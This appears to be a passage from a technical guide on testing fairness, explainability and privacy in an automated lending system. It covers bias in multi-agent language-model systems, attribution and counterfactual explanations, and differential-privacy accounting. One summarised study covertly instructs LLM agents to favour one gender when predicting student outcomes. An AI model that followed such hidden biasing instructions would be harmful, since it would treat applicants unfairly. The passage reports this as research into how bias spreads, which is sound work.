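Some companies now build decision systems from several agents, which are language models that each have a role and exchange messages before they reach an answer. Suppose the lender replaced its human reviewer with three agents that discuss each borderline application. It might hope the agents would correct one another's biases.

Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, tested this on public datasets about income and credit risk. Each system had three different language models, which discussed each case until they agreed, for up to five rounds. In one system, the accuracy gap between women and men ranged from 0.108 to 0.115 for the individual models, but was 0.133 or 0.136 for the group, depending on the form of discussion. In another, one model had a gap of 0.158 and the other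 two were less biased, and the group's gap was between 0.080 and 0.099. For most measures, discussion typically reduced the gap slightly, but in a few cases the gap grew several times larger.

The evidence for any single system is weak. The income tests used only 488 cases. At an accuracy of around 80%, the 95% margin of error on a gap between two groups of 244 people is about seven percentage points, while the reported increase is two to three. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than that margin implies, because every system judged the same cases. The largest increases are relative to the individual model's gap, and if that gap was close to zero, even a small change would look large. The study does establish that nobody could have inferred the group's result from the results of its members.

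In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) secretly instructed some agents to favour female or male students in borderline cases when predicting who would pass a course. They measured the shift in predictions by adding the fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate to the rise in the other group's. The largest system had one agent that summarised patterns in the data, one that made predictions, and a judge that made the final decision when the prediction differed from that of a conventional statistical model.

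With Google's Gemini 3, biasing the agents one at a time shifted the predictions by 0.077, 0.103 and 0.008, a total of 0.188. Biasing all three together shifted them by 0.366. The researchers conclude that interaction amplifies bias beyond the sum of its parts. For the same dataset and instruction, however, their figures show that the joint effect exceeded the sum for Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4 but was smaller than the sum for the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen models.

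The conventional model was a useful safeguard. When only the predicting agent was biased, the full system's shift was on average 74% smaller than in a system without the conventional model and the judge. The protection weakened when the judge was also biased, because there were more disagreements and the judge settled them. The datasets had only 395 and 649 students, so the exact figures may not carry over to lending.

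Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, found that preferences grew stronger as agents passed their reasoning along a chain. In each of 70 scenarios, the agents divided probabilities among three people of different ages, genders and ethnicities. Later agents concentrated the probability more heavily on one person, even when the researchers gave the agents different professions or roles. Using an agent to reflect on the earlier answers reduced the effect for some models, but only temporarily.

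Their main measure is how unequal the three probabilities are, which differs from a gap between groups. A chain could become more confident in every scenario and still favour women in half of them and men in the other half. But the researchers also observed overall preferences, such as one for younger people. Most of the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

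The lender would need to test the three agents together on its own loan applications, even if each agent had passed a bias test. It would have to repeat the joint test whenever it changed an agent's model or instructions, or the order in which the agents respond, because any of these changes can alter the joint decision while each agent still passes its own test.

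## How to specify and test explainability

The requirement "the system shall be explainable" is as hard to test as "applicants must be treated fairly", because it does not specify who needs to understand what. Kohl, Baum and colleagues (2019) noted in *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* that people who demand explainability often leave its meaning unclear, and proposed handling it like any other non-functional requirement.

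### A definition with blanks to fill in

For *Exploring Explainability*, Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021) reviewed 229 papers and discussed the competing definitions with philosophers and psychologists. Their own definition is essentially that a system is explainable about an aspect X, to an addressee A, in a context C, if an explainer can give A information that enables A to understand X in C.

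A requirement has to specify each of these elements. The aspect may be the criteria behind one decision, the model's internal parameters or its accuracy. The context includes time pressure and what is at stake. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) allows the explainer to be the system itself, another system or a human expert, so the lender could meet a requirement partly through an employee who answers the phone. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) adds the goal that the explanation should achieve.

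For the loan system, filling in the blanks gives very different requirements for a refused applicant, the reviewer and an outside auditor. The thresholds in the table are invented.

| | Refused applicant | Reviewer | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect | Why the lender refused this application | What drove the credit score in this case, and how reliable such scores are | How the whole system decides, across all applications |
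| Context | At home, with one letter | A few minutes per case, before the decision | Several weeks, with access to logs |
| Explainer | The letter, and an employee by phone | The review screen | Documentation, and the product team |
| Goal | Correct an error, contest the refusal or apply again with better chances | Notice scores that are wrong | Find breaches of law or of the lender's own rules |
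| Acceptance criterion | At least 80% of test readers can name the actual reason and a next step | Reviewers overrule at least 70% of deliberately wrong scores, and no more correct ones than before | The auditor can reconstruct how the system reached 200 randomly chosen decisions |

The context matters as much as the addressee. If the lender cuts the reviewer's time from five minutes to one, a screen that passed its test may stop being useful.

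Leue and colleagues also want the definition of an explanation to include quality, by requiring "provably correct" information that measurably helps someone from the target group to understand. It is reasonable to measure whether explanations help, but the loan system can't be expected to meet the standard of proof. Leue and colleagues want engineers to deduce explanations from provably correct models of the system and its surroundings, though they concede that models of the surroundings involve idealisation. Nobody has a provably correct model of a reviewer's judgement. The lender can instead require every stated reason to match the logs of the decision.

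### How attribution and counterfactual methods work

Feature attribution methods assign each input a number for its contribution to a model's output in one case. LIME fits a simple model that imitates the original one for cases close to the applicant's, and uses the simple model's coefficients as the contributions. SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. It starts with a default value for every input, such as the average, and replaces the defaults one at a time with the applicant's real values. The change in the output after each replacement counts as that input's contribution. Since the changes depend on the order of replacement, the Shapley value is the average over all orders:

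φ_j = (1 / d!) · Σ [f(B ∪ {j}) − f(B)]

Here d is the number of inputs, the sum runs over all d! orders, and B is the set of inputs replaced before input j. With many inputs there are too many orders to calculate, so SHAP samples them.

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, constructed a small example in which these values mislead. In credit terms, suppose a risk score depends on three warning signs, each 1 if present and 0 if absent: a missed payment (A₁), high debts (A₂) and a short time in the current job (A₃). The lender refuses anyone whose score is 1 or more:

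Score = A₁ + A₂ + 10·A₁·A₃ + 10·A₂·A₃

An applicant with all three signs scores 22. If the signs enter in the order A₁, A₂, A₃, they add 1, 1 and 20. In the order A₃, A₁, A₂, they add 0, 11 and 11. Averaged over all six orders, the missed payment adds 6, the high debts add 6 and the short employment adds 10. A letter based on these values would give short employment as the main reason. But short employment had no effect on the decision, because with a longer employment history the applicant would still score 2 and the lender would still refuse her.

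Applying SHAP to the decision instead of the score corrects this error and gives values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The applicant would have to remove both the missed payment and the high debts to get the loan. However, if the score were A₁ · A₂, the values would be the same, although removing either the missed payment or the high debts would be enough. She therefore cannot tell from the values whether she has to remove both or only one.

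A counterfactual explanation identifies inputs that would have changed the decision if they had been different. Fernández-Loría and colleagues define it as a set of inputs E that meets two conditions. Let C(x) be the decision on application x, and let x_E be the same application with the inputs in E set to chosen replacement values. Then

C(x_E) ≠ C(x), and C(x_E′) = C(x) for every smaller set E′ within E

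The first condition requires that changing the whole set changes the decision, and the second excludes unnecessary inputs. With the original score, the only explanation is the missed payment and the high debts together. With the score A₁ · A₂, there are two explanations, each with one input.

The method still leaves choices to people. The replacement value might be the average applicant's income, which could satisfy a manager, or the income of similar applicants who got a loan, which is more useful to the person refused. One refusal can also have several explanations. In one of the researchers' examples, the loan amount, the income and the credit-bureau scores each explained the refusal. The method lets developers set a penalty for changing each input, so that the search favors practical suggestions over, for example, changing the person's sex. That setting suits a letter to an applicant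 but would be dangerous in an auditor's tool, because it could hide that sex had affected the decision.

### A correct explanation of the wrong component

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant because her debts amount to 45% of her income and its fixed limit is 40%. The credit model estimates a 91% chance that she will repay, which is above the 85% threshold. An attribution tool correctly reports that her eight months in her current job lowered this estimate more than anything else. If the lender gives that as the reason in its refusal letter, she may wait a year, apply again and be refused again because her debts still exceed the limit. No test of the credit model or the attribution tool would detect the error, since both worked as intended.

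The fraud screen causes a similar problem. A high fraud score may send an application to the reviewer, who refuses it because he cannot verify the address. This refusal does not depend on the credit model's inputs, and the fraud model's supplier gives the lender only a number.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues distinguish between explaining a prediction and explaining a decision that uses it. For example, a lender might accept an applicant with a high risk of default if the interest rate is high enough. Their definition of an explanation covers the whole decision procedure, which can include several models and ordinary rules. The lender could search for counterfactuals across its fraud screen, credit model and fixed rules if the supplier lets it submit altered applications. The search cannot include the reviewer, because nobody can ask him to decide the same case hundreds of times with small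 changes.

Attribution can also cover a series of models owned by different companies. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) simulated a bank whose model used a fraud score and a credit score from two other firms. An attribution for the bank's model alone would show a consumer that her fraud score mattered, which is of little use to her. In the proposed method, the bank calculates how much each score contributed and sends that figure to the firm that produced the score. Each firm then divides its figure among its own model's inputs, so no company has to give another access to its model.

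This method would help a lender that fed the fraud score into its credit model. In the loan system, the fraud score only determines who goes to the reviewer, so there is no contribution to pass back. The method also needs the supplier's cooperation, which the lender would have to secure by contract.

### Testing the reasons against the decision path

*Explainable software systems* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2022) extends the same researchers' earlier work with a reference model that connects an explainability requirement to design choices and then to evaluation methods. The lender should first evaluate fidelity, meaning whether the stated reasons are the ones that produced the decision.

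The product team can write test applications with a known cause of refusal. Some exceed only the debt limit, some fall below only the credit threshold, and some fail both. The team sends them through the whole system and checks the resulting letters. If 300 letters are all correct, the lender can be 95% confident that the error rate for applications of this type is below about 1%.

For real automatic refusals, the team can change only the inputs that the letter names and run the application through every stage again:

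1. Set the named inputs to values that should be acceptable, such as debts at 35% of income.
2. If the system still refuses, the letter has left out a cause.
3. If the system approves, restore the original values one at a time. If restoring an input does not bring back the refusal, that input was unnecessary to the explanation.

The first step must change all the named inputs together. An applicant who fails both the debt limit and the credit threshold would still be refused if only one problem were fixed, so a test that changed one input at a time would wrongly show that neither mattered. The code must also check every rule, even after one has failed; otherwise the log will contain only one of the applicant's two problems.

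Reviewers' decisions need a different test. Reviewers should record their reasons when they decide, before the system drafts the letter. The team can then compare the letter with the record, and a second reviewer can judge whether the file supports the recorded reasons. This would catch careless or invented reasons, but it cannot prove that a plausible reason was the real one.

### Testing whether the addressee understands

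Chazette and colleagues point out that defining explainability through understanding makes it measurable, for example with questionnaires or usability tests. The lender could recruit 100 people whose education and first languages resemble those of its applicants. Each would read a refusal letter, then state the main reason for the refusal, the facts the lender relied on, and what the applicant could do if one of those facts was wrong. This is more informative than asking whether the letter was clear, because readers can wrongly believe they understood it.

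The sample size matters here as it does for fairness. If 88 of the 100 readers answer correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 93%, so its lower end only just meets the 80% requirement. Leue and colleagues require an explanation to help any representative of the target group, so the lender should also check the results for people reading in a second language, because a good average could hide their difficulties.

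Readability formulas are a cheap first check. The Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade needed to read a text:

Grade = 0.39 · (words / sentences) + 11.8 · (syllables / words) − 15.59

A readability formula measures only the length of sentences and words, so it would give "Your SHAP sum is low" an excellent grade even though the sentence would not help an applicant understand the decision.

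A test of explanations for the reviewer should measure the reviewer's decisions. Chazette and colleagues found research in which explanations led users to agree with incorrect suggestions, so a reviewer may like an explanation that makes his decisions worse. The lender could give reviewers past cases in which some scores are deliberately wrong, and show an explanation with a random half of them. The explanation is useful if it helps reviewers overrule more of the wrong scores without also overruling more of the correct ones.

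### Testing whether the applicant can act on the result

According to Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, US lenders typically choose the reasons for a refusal letter by running SHAP or LIME and listing the inputs with the highest scores. The researchers tested whether changing those inputs would get the applicant a loan. For each input j, they calculated a responsiveness score, the share of feasible changes to that input that would lead to approval:

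μ_j(x) = Pr(f(x + a) = approval | a ∈ A_j(x))

A_j(x) contains the changes that person x could make through input j, and their side effects on other inputs. For example, a 24-year-old applicant with three loans and no guarantor could reduce her loans to two, one or none. If the model would approve her with two loans or none but not with one, the score for loans is 2/3. If finding a guarantor always leads to approval, the score for guarantor is 1. Age scores 0 because she cannot change it.

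Cheon and colleagues applied this to three public lending datasets, with up to four reasons per refusal. On a dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO, a simple statistical model refused 56% of applicants. Of those refused, 41% could have obtained approval by changing one input and 37% only by changing several together. The remaining 22% could not have obtained it by any permitted change. In 77% of the SHAP explanations and 93% of the LIME explanations, no listed input would have led to approval if changed alone. Removing unchangeable inputs, such as age, from the lists lowered the SHAP figure only to 70%.

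These percentages overstate the failings of the explanation methods, because no single change could have helped 59% of the people refused. SHAP gave at least one useful input to 23% of all those refused, which is a little over half of the 41% whom a single change could have helped. LIME did so for fewer than a fifth of that 41%. The study also counted any logically possible change as feasible, however difficult, so real applicants have fewer options than these figures suggest.

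Some results pointed to faults in the model itself. On another dataset, the model rejected a person who was using 99% of her available credit. It would have approved her at 66% but not at 55%. Another applicant would have qualified only by earning less. A lender that ran this test before release would have good reason to rebuild the model, because no wording in a letter could make such behaviour acceptable.

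Cheon and colleagues propose listing only responsive inputs, those an applicant could change to gain approval. When no change would help, they would withhold the explanation and alert developers or regulators. A US lender could not simply adopt this, because it must give every refused applicant the actual principal reasons. Those reasons are useful even when the applicant cannot change them. A past missed payment will stay on her record, but seeing it in the letter lets her object that the payment was not hers. The letter should therefore give the true reasons first and then list separately any changes that would have led to approval. The lender must calculate these changes for the whole automatic process, because an improvement that is enough for the credit model may still leave her above the lender's debt limit.

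The product team needs a separate test of whether people can contest a decision. The team could plant an error in some test applications, such as an income with a digit missing, and ask the readers to use the letter to find it and complain. The requirement could be that most readers notice the error, someone with authority to change the decision answers the complaint within ten working days, and every stage, including the fraud screen, then uses the corrected income.

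### What developers produce when a policy demands explanations

In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a clear written policy leads developers to produce good explanations. They ran two controlled experiments with 194 participants from a graduate course on software engineering and machine learning.

The participants designed explanations for a hypothetical low-cost device that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Nurses or volunteers would use it in mobile clinics or patients' homes. A model grades the disease from 0 to 4 from a picture of the eye and the patient's age and gender. The course had already taught participants about transparency and explanation techniques for about four hours. They received a trained model and data, and had about eight hours to write a global explanation of the product,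 such as a handbook, and explanations of individual diagnoses.

In the first experiment, 124 participants each received one of six versions of a policy. The text was either one sentence or that sentence with a detailed list of requirements. The stated purpose was either to preserve people's dignity or to help people work effectively with AI, and some versions stated no purpose. Participants assessed their own compliance, and compliance did not affect their grades. In the second experiment, 70 participants received the detailed policy, learned that their readers would be nurses and patients, and knew that compliance would count towards their grade.

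The policy's wording made little difference. Participants tended to include what came naturally, such as the model's accuracy, even when their version of the policy did not ask for it. They often ignored its requirements, such as naming the organisation responsible. In the first experiment, 98% of individual explanations highlighted parts of the eye image, usually with a ready-made tool and often without advice on how to read the picture.

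Enforcement raised compliance with almost every requirement. Even so, only 20% of the graded participants stated which personal data the system had used, and 47% provided a way to report misuse or harm. Across both experiments, only four individual explanations met the policy's eighth-grade reading level.

Enforcement hardly improved the quality of the explanations. The researchers judged that 88% of all solutions were probably incomprehensible without expertise in machine learning. For individual explanations, the figure was 87.7% without enforcement and 85.7% with it. One participant printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. Another attributed a diagnosis to an input named "image_embedding_973". About a fifth of the explanations for patients relied on unexplained medical terms, and 66% of participants described the model without connecting it to the clinic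 or the patient's next steps. Enforcement significantly reduced only this last problem, mainly in the handbooks, because the policy required developers to write about harms and how to report them.

The participants were students, although 63% had some experience as data scientists through work, research or an internship. Unlike a real product team, they could not consult nurses or patients. The researchers judged the explanations themselves and did not test them on the intended readers, but they had interviewed clinicians and patients beforehand, and their raters agreed closely. Participants were randomly assigned to the six wordings, but the second experiment took place in another semester and named the audience as well as enforcing the policy. Comparing the experiments therefore gives weaker evidence than comparing the wordings. One requirement that the researchers did not enforce showed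 no improvement, which supports their view that enforcement caused the other gains.

Nahar and colleagues conclude that developers should not be expected to design explanations for end users without further training or support. They attribute most of the failures to participants being unable to see the product as an end user would, and recommend interviews, personas and tests with users. They note that a few participants did produce suitable explanations with the same preparation.

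A developer's claim of compliance is poor evidence of it. Participants often claimed to have met requirements that they had plainly missed. *The Balancing Act of Policies in Developing Machine Learning Explanations* (Tjaden, 2025), a separate report on the first experiment, reports that 58% of those with the short policy claimed their explanations served its purpose, compared with 28% of those with the long one. The explanations were generally poor in both groups. Even if the lender's model team says the refusal letter is clear, the product team should test it on readers.

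### What practitioners do about explanations

Interviews suggest that the students' habits are also common in industry. Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability*, interviewed 14 practitioners from 11 companies, nine of them German. The practitioners' definitions of explainability varied with their jobs. Some emphasised trust, others debugging, and one avoiding bias. They often used SHAP or LIME for technical colleagues but had no standard method for end users, and several reported no standard practice at all.

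Ten of the 14 said that communicating with non-technical people was a challenge, and seven mentioned the lack of standard approaches. One data engineer said it was difficult to work out the requirements for explanations and decide whom they are for. When asked about trade-offs, nine mentioned security or privacy, and seven mentioned accuracy. In one example, a detailed explanation of why an insurer suspects fraud could teach fraudsters how to avoid detection. The lender has the same problem with its fraud screen. It might tell the applicant that it could not verify her address, so that she can correct it, without revealing the fraud score's cut-off.

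Two practitioners said that it is hard to keep explanations valid when the data change. After each retraining, the lender could test whether its explanations are still valid by applying the advice in last year's letters to the old applications and counting how many the retrained system would approve.

The interviewers recruited participants through their own contacts and referrals, so the counts do not show how common each problem is across the industry. They also recorded what participants said about their explanations but did not examine the explanations themselves.

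### Whether a simple explanation has to be wrong

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) argues that mathematics limits what any explanation can achieve. It treats a model as a function f and an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates f. It measures complexity by K(f), the length of the shortest program that computes f. If g is simpler than f, so that K(g) < K(f), the two must differ on at least one input, because identical functions have the same shortest program.

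Rao concludes from this and related results that no regulation can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can interpret and negligible error at the same time. He suggests that some current regulatory proposals implicitly require something impossible.

The basic theorem is correct, but it does not establish how often the explanation is wrong. The two functions might differ on one application in a billion or on a third of them. Rao derives stronger bounds for certain classes of function, for which the complexity of an accurate explanation can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Program length is also an imperfect measure of what people find hard. For example, a very short program can generate numbers that nobody could predict by hand, while a long price list is easy to use.

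A more important objection is that most explanations are not meant to replace the model. "We refused your application because your debts exceed 40% of your income" can be true of one applicant without predicting what happens to any other. Rao himself shows that a local explanation, which covers only similar cases, can be much simpler than the model and still be accurate for those cases. Nahar and colleagues point out that a doctor explaining a diagnosis also gives a partial account, adapted to what the patient needs. Such an account can be adequate if the requirement states who it is for and what its purpose is, which the definition by Chazette and colleagues helps to ensure.

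The limit does affect the auditor, who may want a short summary of how the system treats everyone. Suppose the product team offers twelve rules that reproduce 97% of last year's automatic decisions. The requirement should state the minimum share of decisions that the rules must reproduce and which applications are used to measure it, and the team should give the auditor the other 3% to inspect. If most of those cases are self-employed applicants, the summary is wrong about the group that the auditor may most need to examine.

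## How to specify and test privacy beyond the model

A privacy requirement for the loan system has to cover more than what people can infer from the credit model, because applicants' data also reach the supplier, the reviewer's screen, the letter and the logs.

### Four promises and the parts they bind

A lender can promise to limit what data it collects and for what purposes, who can see the data, how long it keeps them, and what its outputs reveal. Much of this comes from the GDPR. The figures in the examples are invented.

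| Promise | Example requirement | Parts of the loan system it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Collection and purpose | The form asks only for data that a rule, a model or a law needs, and the lender uses fraud scores only to detect fraud | The form, the inputs of each model, the supplier's contract |
| Access | Only the assigned reviewer and two support roles can open an application, and the system records each opening | The review screen, the databases, the logs |
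| Deletion | The lender deletes refused applications after 24 months, and from backups within another 90 days | The logs, backups, copies of training data, the supplier's copies |
| Outputs | Nobody can learn much about one borrower's record from the models and statistics the lender releases | The credit model, published statistics, explanations |

Keeping one of these promises does not make up for breaking another. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft for the US standards institute NIST, warns that a breach of the raw data nullifies a mathematical guarantee about outputs.

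Limits on what data may be used for are hard to test because the same field can have both a permitted and a forbidden use. The product team can make these limits testable by listing the permitted uses of every field. If the fraud score may be used only to decide who goes to the reviewer, an automatic check can block any release that uses the score as an input to the credit model.

### From a data-flow diagram to requirements

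LINDDUN is a method for finding privacy threats in a system's design. According to *Evaluating the Efficacy of LINDDUN GO for Privacy Threat Modeling*, Deng and colleagues published it in 2011, taking STRIDE, a method for security threats, as their inspiration. The analysts work in three steps:

1. They draw a data-flow diagram. For the loan system, it shows the people and companies outside the system (the applicant and the supplier), the processes (the models, the fixed rules and the review), the data stores, the flows between them, and the boundaries where data pass into someone else's control.
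2. They go through the diagram and ask, for each part, whether any of seven types of threat could arise there. A "threat tree" for each type leads from the general threat to specific causes.
3. They rank the threats, choose a response to each, and write it down as a requirement.

The initials of the seven types form the method's name.

| Threat type | Possible threat in the loan system | Resulting requirement |
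|---|---|---|
| Linking | The supplier combines one person's applications to different lenders into a history | The supplier uses each application only for this lender's score and deletes it after 30 days |
| Identifying | A data scientist recognises a borrower from her postcode, occupation and date of birth | Training records contain regions and age bands, and at least ten borrowers share every combination |
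| Non-repudiation | The form saves an admission that the applicant typed and then erased, so she can no longer deny it | The form stores only what the applicant submits |
| Detecting | An error message reveals that someone with this email address has already applied | The form gives the same reply whether or not an earlier application exists |
| Data disclosure | The logs hold full bank statements, although the models need only monthly income | The system stores the income figure and deletes the statement within 30 days |
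| Unawareness and unintervenability | The applicant does not know about the supplier and cannot correct what it holds | The form names the supplier, and corrections reach every stage within ten working days |
| Non-compliance | Old copies of the training data outlast the lender's own deletion deadline | A monthly job finds and deletes every expired copy |

Removing names would not eliminate the threat of identification. Near and Darais recount how, in 1997, Latanya Sweeney found the governor of Massachusetts in a medical database without names by matching sex, postcode and birth date with the public voter register. She found that these three facts single out 87% of the US population.

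*PriMod4AI* (2026) criticises LINDDUN for concentrating on design and missing risks that arise during training, inference and deployment. An analyst can add training to the diagram as a process, but still needs to know what can go wrong there. In *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI*, Liao, Bellemans and colleagues (2026) try to supply this knowledge for generative AI. They reviewed the research literature. Three researchers also applied LINDDUN to a chatbot for personnel departments and checked the resulting threats with two practitioners. Based on this work, they changed three of LINDDUN's seven threat types and added 100 examples.

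They then tried the extended version on a system with several AI agents and concluded that it supports a comprehensive analysis. They designed the framework for software engineers without deep knowledge of generative AI, but experts in privacy and threat modelling validated it. Whether ordinary product teams would find the same threats is still unknown.

LINDDUN and similar methods also concentrate on identifying threats rather than solutions, as *The Right Tool for the Job* (2026) notes. The lender's analysts could discover that the credit model might reveal who is in its training data and still not know what to require of the model team.

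### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy turns "the model should reveal little about any borrower" into a number. Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024), in *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*, give the standard definition. A randomised procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one element and for any set of outcomes O,

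P[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · P[A(S′) ∈ O] + δ

For the lender, A is the training procedure, S contains one borrower's record, and in S′ that record is missing or different. The definition is useful only if training is random. The usual method limits how much one record can change each training step, then adds random noise to it.

The factor e^ε limits how much more likely an outcome can be with a person's record than without it. Suppose δ is zero and someone thinks there is an even chance that the record is in the training data. With ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so studying the model can raise the odds from 1:1 to at most 1.65:1, a probability of about 62%. A δ above zero allows for rare outcomes in which this limit fails.

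The guarantee does not prevent every unwelcome inference. If the credit model learns that seasonal workers default more often, people can draw conclusions about any seasonal worker, even one who has never borrowed from this lender. The guarantee also protects only the people in the training data. A new applicant's score and letter must depend on her data, so she needs the promises about access, purpose and deletion.

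### Eight retrainings and one privacy budget

The lender retrains its credit model every quarter and keeps a borrower's record in the training data for two years, so her record contributes to eight models. Basic composition, the simplest way to combine the models' privacy guarantees, adds their ε values. The privacy budget is the maximum total the team allows.

| Retrainings that use her record | Total ε | Greatest change in the odds, e^ε | Highest probability, starting from 50% |
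|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 62% |
| 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 4 | 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 8 | 4 | 55 | 98% |

The model team could truthfully report ε = 0.5 after every retraining while the protection for a borrower whose record stayed in the data became very weak. These figures are upper limits on what someone could learn about the borrower, so the actual leak may be smaller. But once the total reaches ε = 4, the guarantee rules out very little.

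The lender can reduce the total by removing records from the training data after a year, which halves it to 2. It can also calculate more precisely. Basic composition assumes that every retraining reveals as much as it possibly can, and that all of it points in the same direction. Some variants of differential privacy track the loss from random noise more closely. One of these, zero-concentrated differential privacy, measures loss by a number ρ (rho), which also adds up, and converts it with the formula

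ε = ρ + 2 · √(ρ · ln(1/δ))

With δ = 10⁻⁷, a retraining with ρ = 0.0038 has an ε of about 0.5. Eight such retrainings have a total ρ of 0.0304, which gives an ε of 1.43 and a factor of 4.2 instead of 55. Better accounting produces this reduction without any change to the models or the noise. The reduction depends on the kind of noise, so the lender cannot assume it for every training method.

### What the written guarantee must fix

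"The credit model is differentially private with ε = 0.5" is too vague to be a requirement. NIST published the final version of its guidance on evaluating such claims in March 2025 (Near, Darais and colleagues), and says the changes since the draft make the language more precise. The draft arranges the parts of a guarantee in a pyramid, with ε at the top, the unit of privacy below it, and security, access control and data collection further down. Each layer depends on those below it.

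**The unit of privacy** is whatever the two datasets in the definition differ by. If it is one loan, the privacy loss of a borrower with three loans in the data is bounded only by three times the stated ε. After eight retrainings at ε = 0.5 each, her bound under basic composition is 12, and e^12 is about 163,000. Near and Darais recommend protecting everything that belongs to one person by default. In their example of taxi records, protecting each trip separately could still reveal where a passenger lives.

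ε has no agreed safe value. The draft describes values up to 1 as conservative, giving strong protection in most cases, and notes that many real deployments have used values between 1 and 20. Experiments have found that the higher values do not always protect people meaningfully.

δ must be much smaller than one divided by the number of people. Suppose the lender has 200,000 borrowers. A procedure that published the whole file of one randomly chosen borrower would satisfy the definition with δ = 10⁻⁵, since each borrower's risk is only one in 200,000. Variants such as the one based on ρ rule out this kind of failure, although people often convert their results to ε and δ for comparison.

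The period a privacy budget covers matters because restarting the budget every two years does not erase what earlier models revealed. The requirement has to limit a person's total privacy loss, or at least how many times the lender can use her record.

**The releases** that use up the privacy budget include the credit model, default rates that the lender publishes from the same records, and trial models that it sends to a consultant. The guarantee does not cover exact statistics released without noise, so the lender has to judge their risk separately.

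The lender's requirement could therefore read:

> All models and statistics that the lender derives from repayment records and releases outside the model team shall together satisfy differential privacy with ε ≤ 1.5 and δ ≤ 10⁻⁷. The unit of privacy is all records of one borrower, as the lender first collected them. No record shall contribute to more than eight retrainings. The model team shall report ρ for every release.

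*Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) describes a card on which companies can publish such details, including the unit, the loss parameters and how the losses combine. The experts in *We Need a Standard* (2025) would add how useful the results are, which mechanism adds the noise, and privacy measurements from tests. These fields would let an outsider check the lender's claim.

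### How a filter can weaken the guarantee

The phrase "as the lender first collected them" addresses a problem that *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated. A proof about training normally covers the data that enter the training procedure, but real systems clean their data first. They often remove near-duplicates, which usually improves privacy because models tend to memorise repeated records.

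Suppose the lender's filter drops applications that closely resemble another one, and one borrower's record causes it to drop four others. With her record, the training data contain hers and not the other four. Without it, they contain the other four. The two versions of the training data therefore differ in five records, not one. To get from one version to the other, we can change one record at a time, and each step can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε. Five steps multiply it by e^(5ε). In general, if one record decides whether k others survive, the limit for that person is

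ε_system = (k + 1) · ε

With ε = 0.5 and k = 4, the limit is 2.5, and the largest possible change in the odds rises from a factor of 1.65 to about 12. If δ is not zero, it also grows, to m · e^((m−1)ε) · δ for m records. In this example m = 5, so the result is about 37 times the original δ.

Debenedetti and colleagues do not state this formula, but their analysis has the same basis. They explain that a filter can greatly increase one record's influence, while the proof for the training procedure assumes that the filter does not. Hu and colleagues derive a matching result for simple mechanisms with δ = 0, where removing duplicates raises the limit to ε(1 + p). Here p is the largest number of other records that one person's record can affect.

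To measure the effect, Debenedetti and colleagues trained image classifiers on a public dataset to which they had added 256 near-copies of one image. Including or leaving out the original image changed the filtered dataset by 256 records. When the proof for the training procedure gave an ε of 1, 1.5 or 3, the privacy loss for the whole system was at least 7.5, 17 or 22, respectively. The researchers estimated these lower limits from how well a test could detect the original image. The experiment used δ = 10⁻⁵. For a group of 256 records and ε = 1, the formula for δ gives a number far above 1, so the original proof no longer guarantees anything about the system.

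The researchers deliberately constructed this extreme case. Hu and colleagues found that common ways of preparing data, such as replacing missing values with the average, add little to the privacy loss when the data are ordinary. If p of n records have a missing value, the limit for simple mechanisms becomes ε · (1 + 2p / (n − p)), under some assumptions about the data and the calculation. With 500 missing values in 10,000 records, the limit rises from 0.5 to about 0.55. But their limits depend on how unusual the data can get, and for some datasets the protection breaks down. One remedy is to test whether the data are safe to use, with a test that itself preserves privacy, and to release nothing if they are not.

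Dropping the filter would be a mistake, because duplicates also weaken the guarantee. If the same borrower appears five times in the training data, a guarantee for one record leaves her with a limit of 5ε. Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend removing duplicates, because repeated data poses the greater risk in practice. The lender can solve the problem more easily than a company that collects text from the internet, because it knows which customer each record belongs to. It can have the filter compare each record only with the same borrower's other records. Removing one borrower then affects nobody else's records, so the guarantee for each person still holds. Similarly, the model team can scale incomes with a range fixed in advance instead of one calculated from the borrowers' data.

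Components that run after training can also reveal data. Debenedetti and colleagues examined filters that block a language model from repeating its training text. A blocked answer can itself show that the text was in the training data, however privately the company trained the model. They also studied a security filter that stores all users' queries and rejects new ones that are too similar. It revealed with perfect accuracy which of 2,000 test images other users had already submitted. A fraud screen that compares applications from different people could similarly let one person find out that another has applied for a loan, and no requirement on the credit model would cover this.

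### What each privacy test can show

| Test | What the lender does | What a pass shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership-inference audit | Tries to tell from a model's outputs whether particular records were in its training data | This method found no more leakage than the guarantee allows | Whether a better method would find more |
| Canary records | Enters invented applicants with unique details, then searches outputs and stores for them | The details did not reach the places searched | Paraphrases, inferences and places nobody searched |
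| Deletion test | Requests deletion for an invented applicant and searches again after the deadline | The stores searched no longer contain the record | What models trained earlier still reveal |
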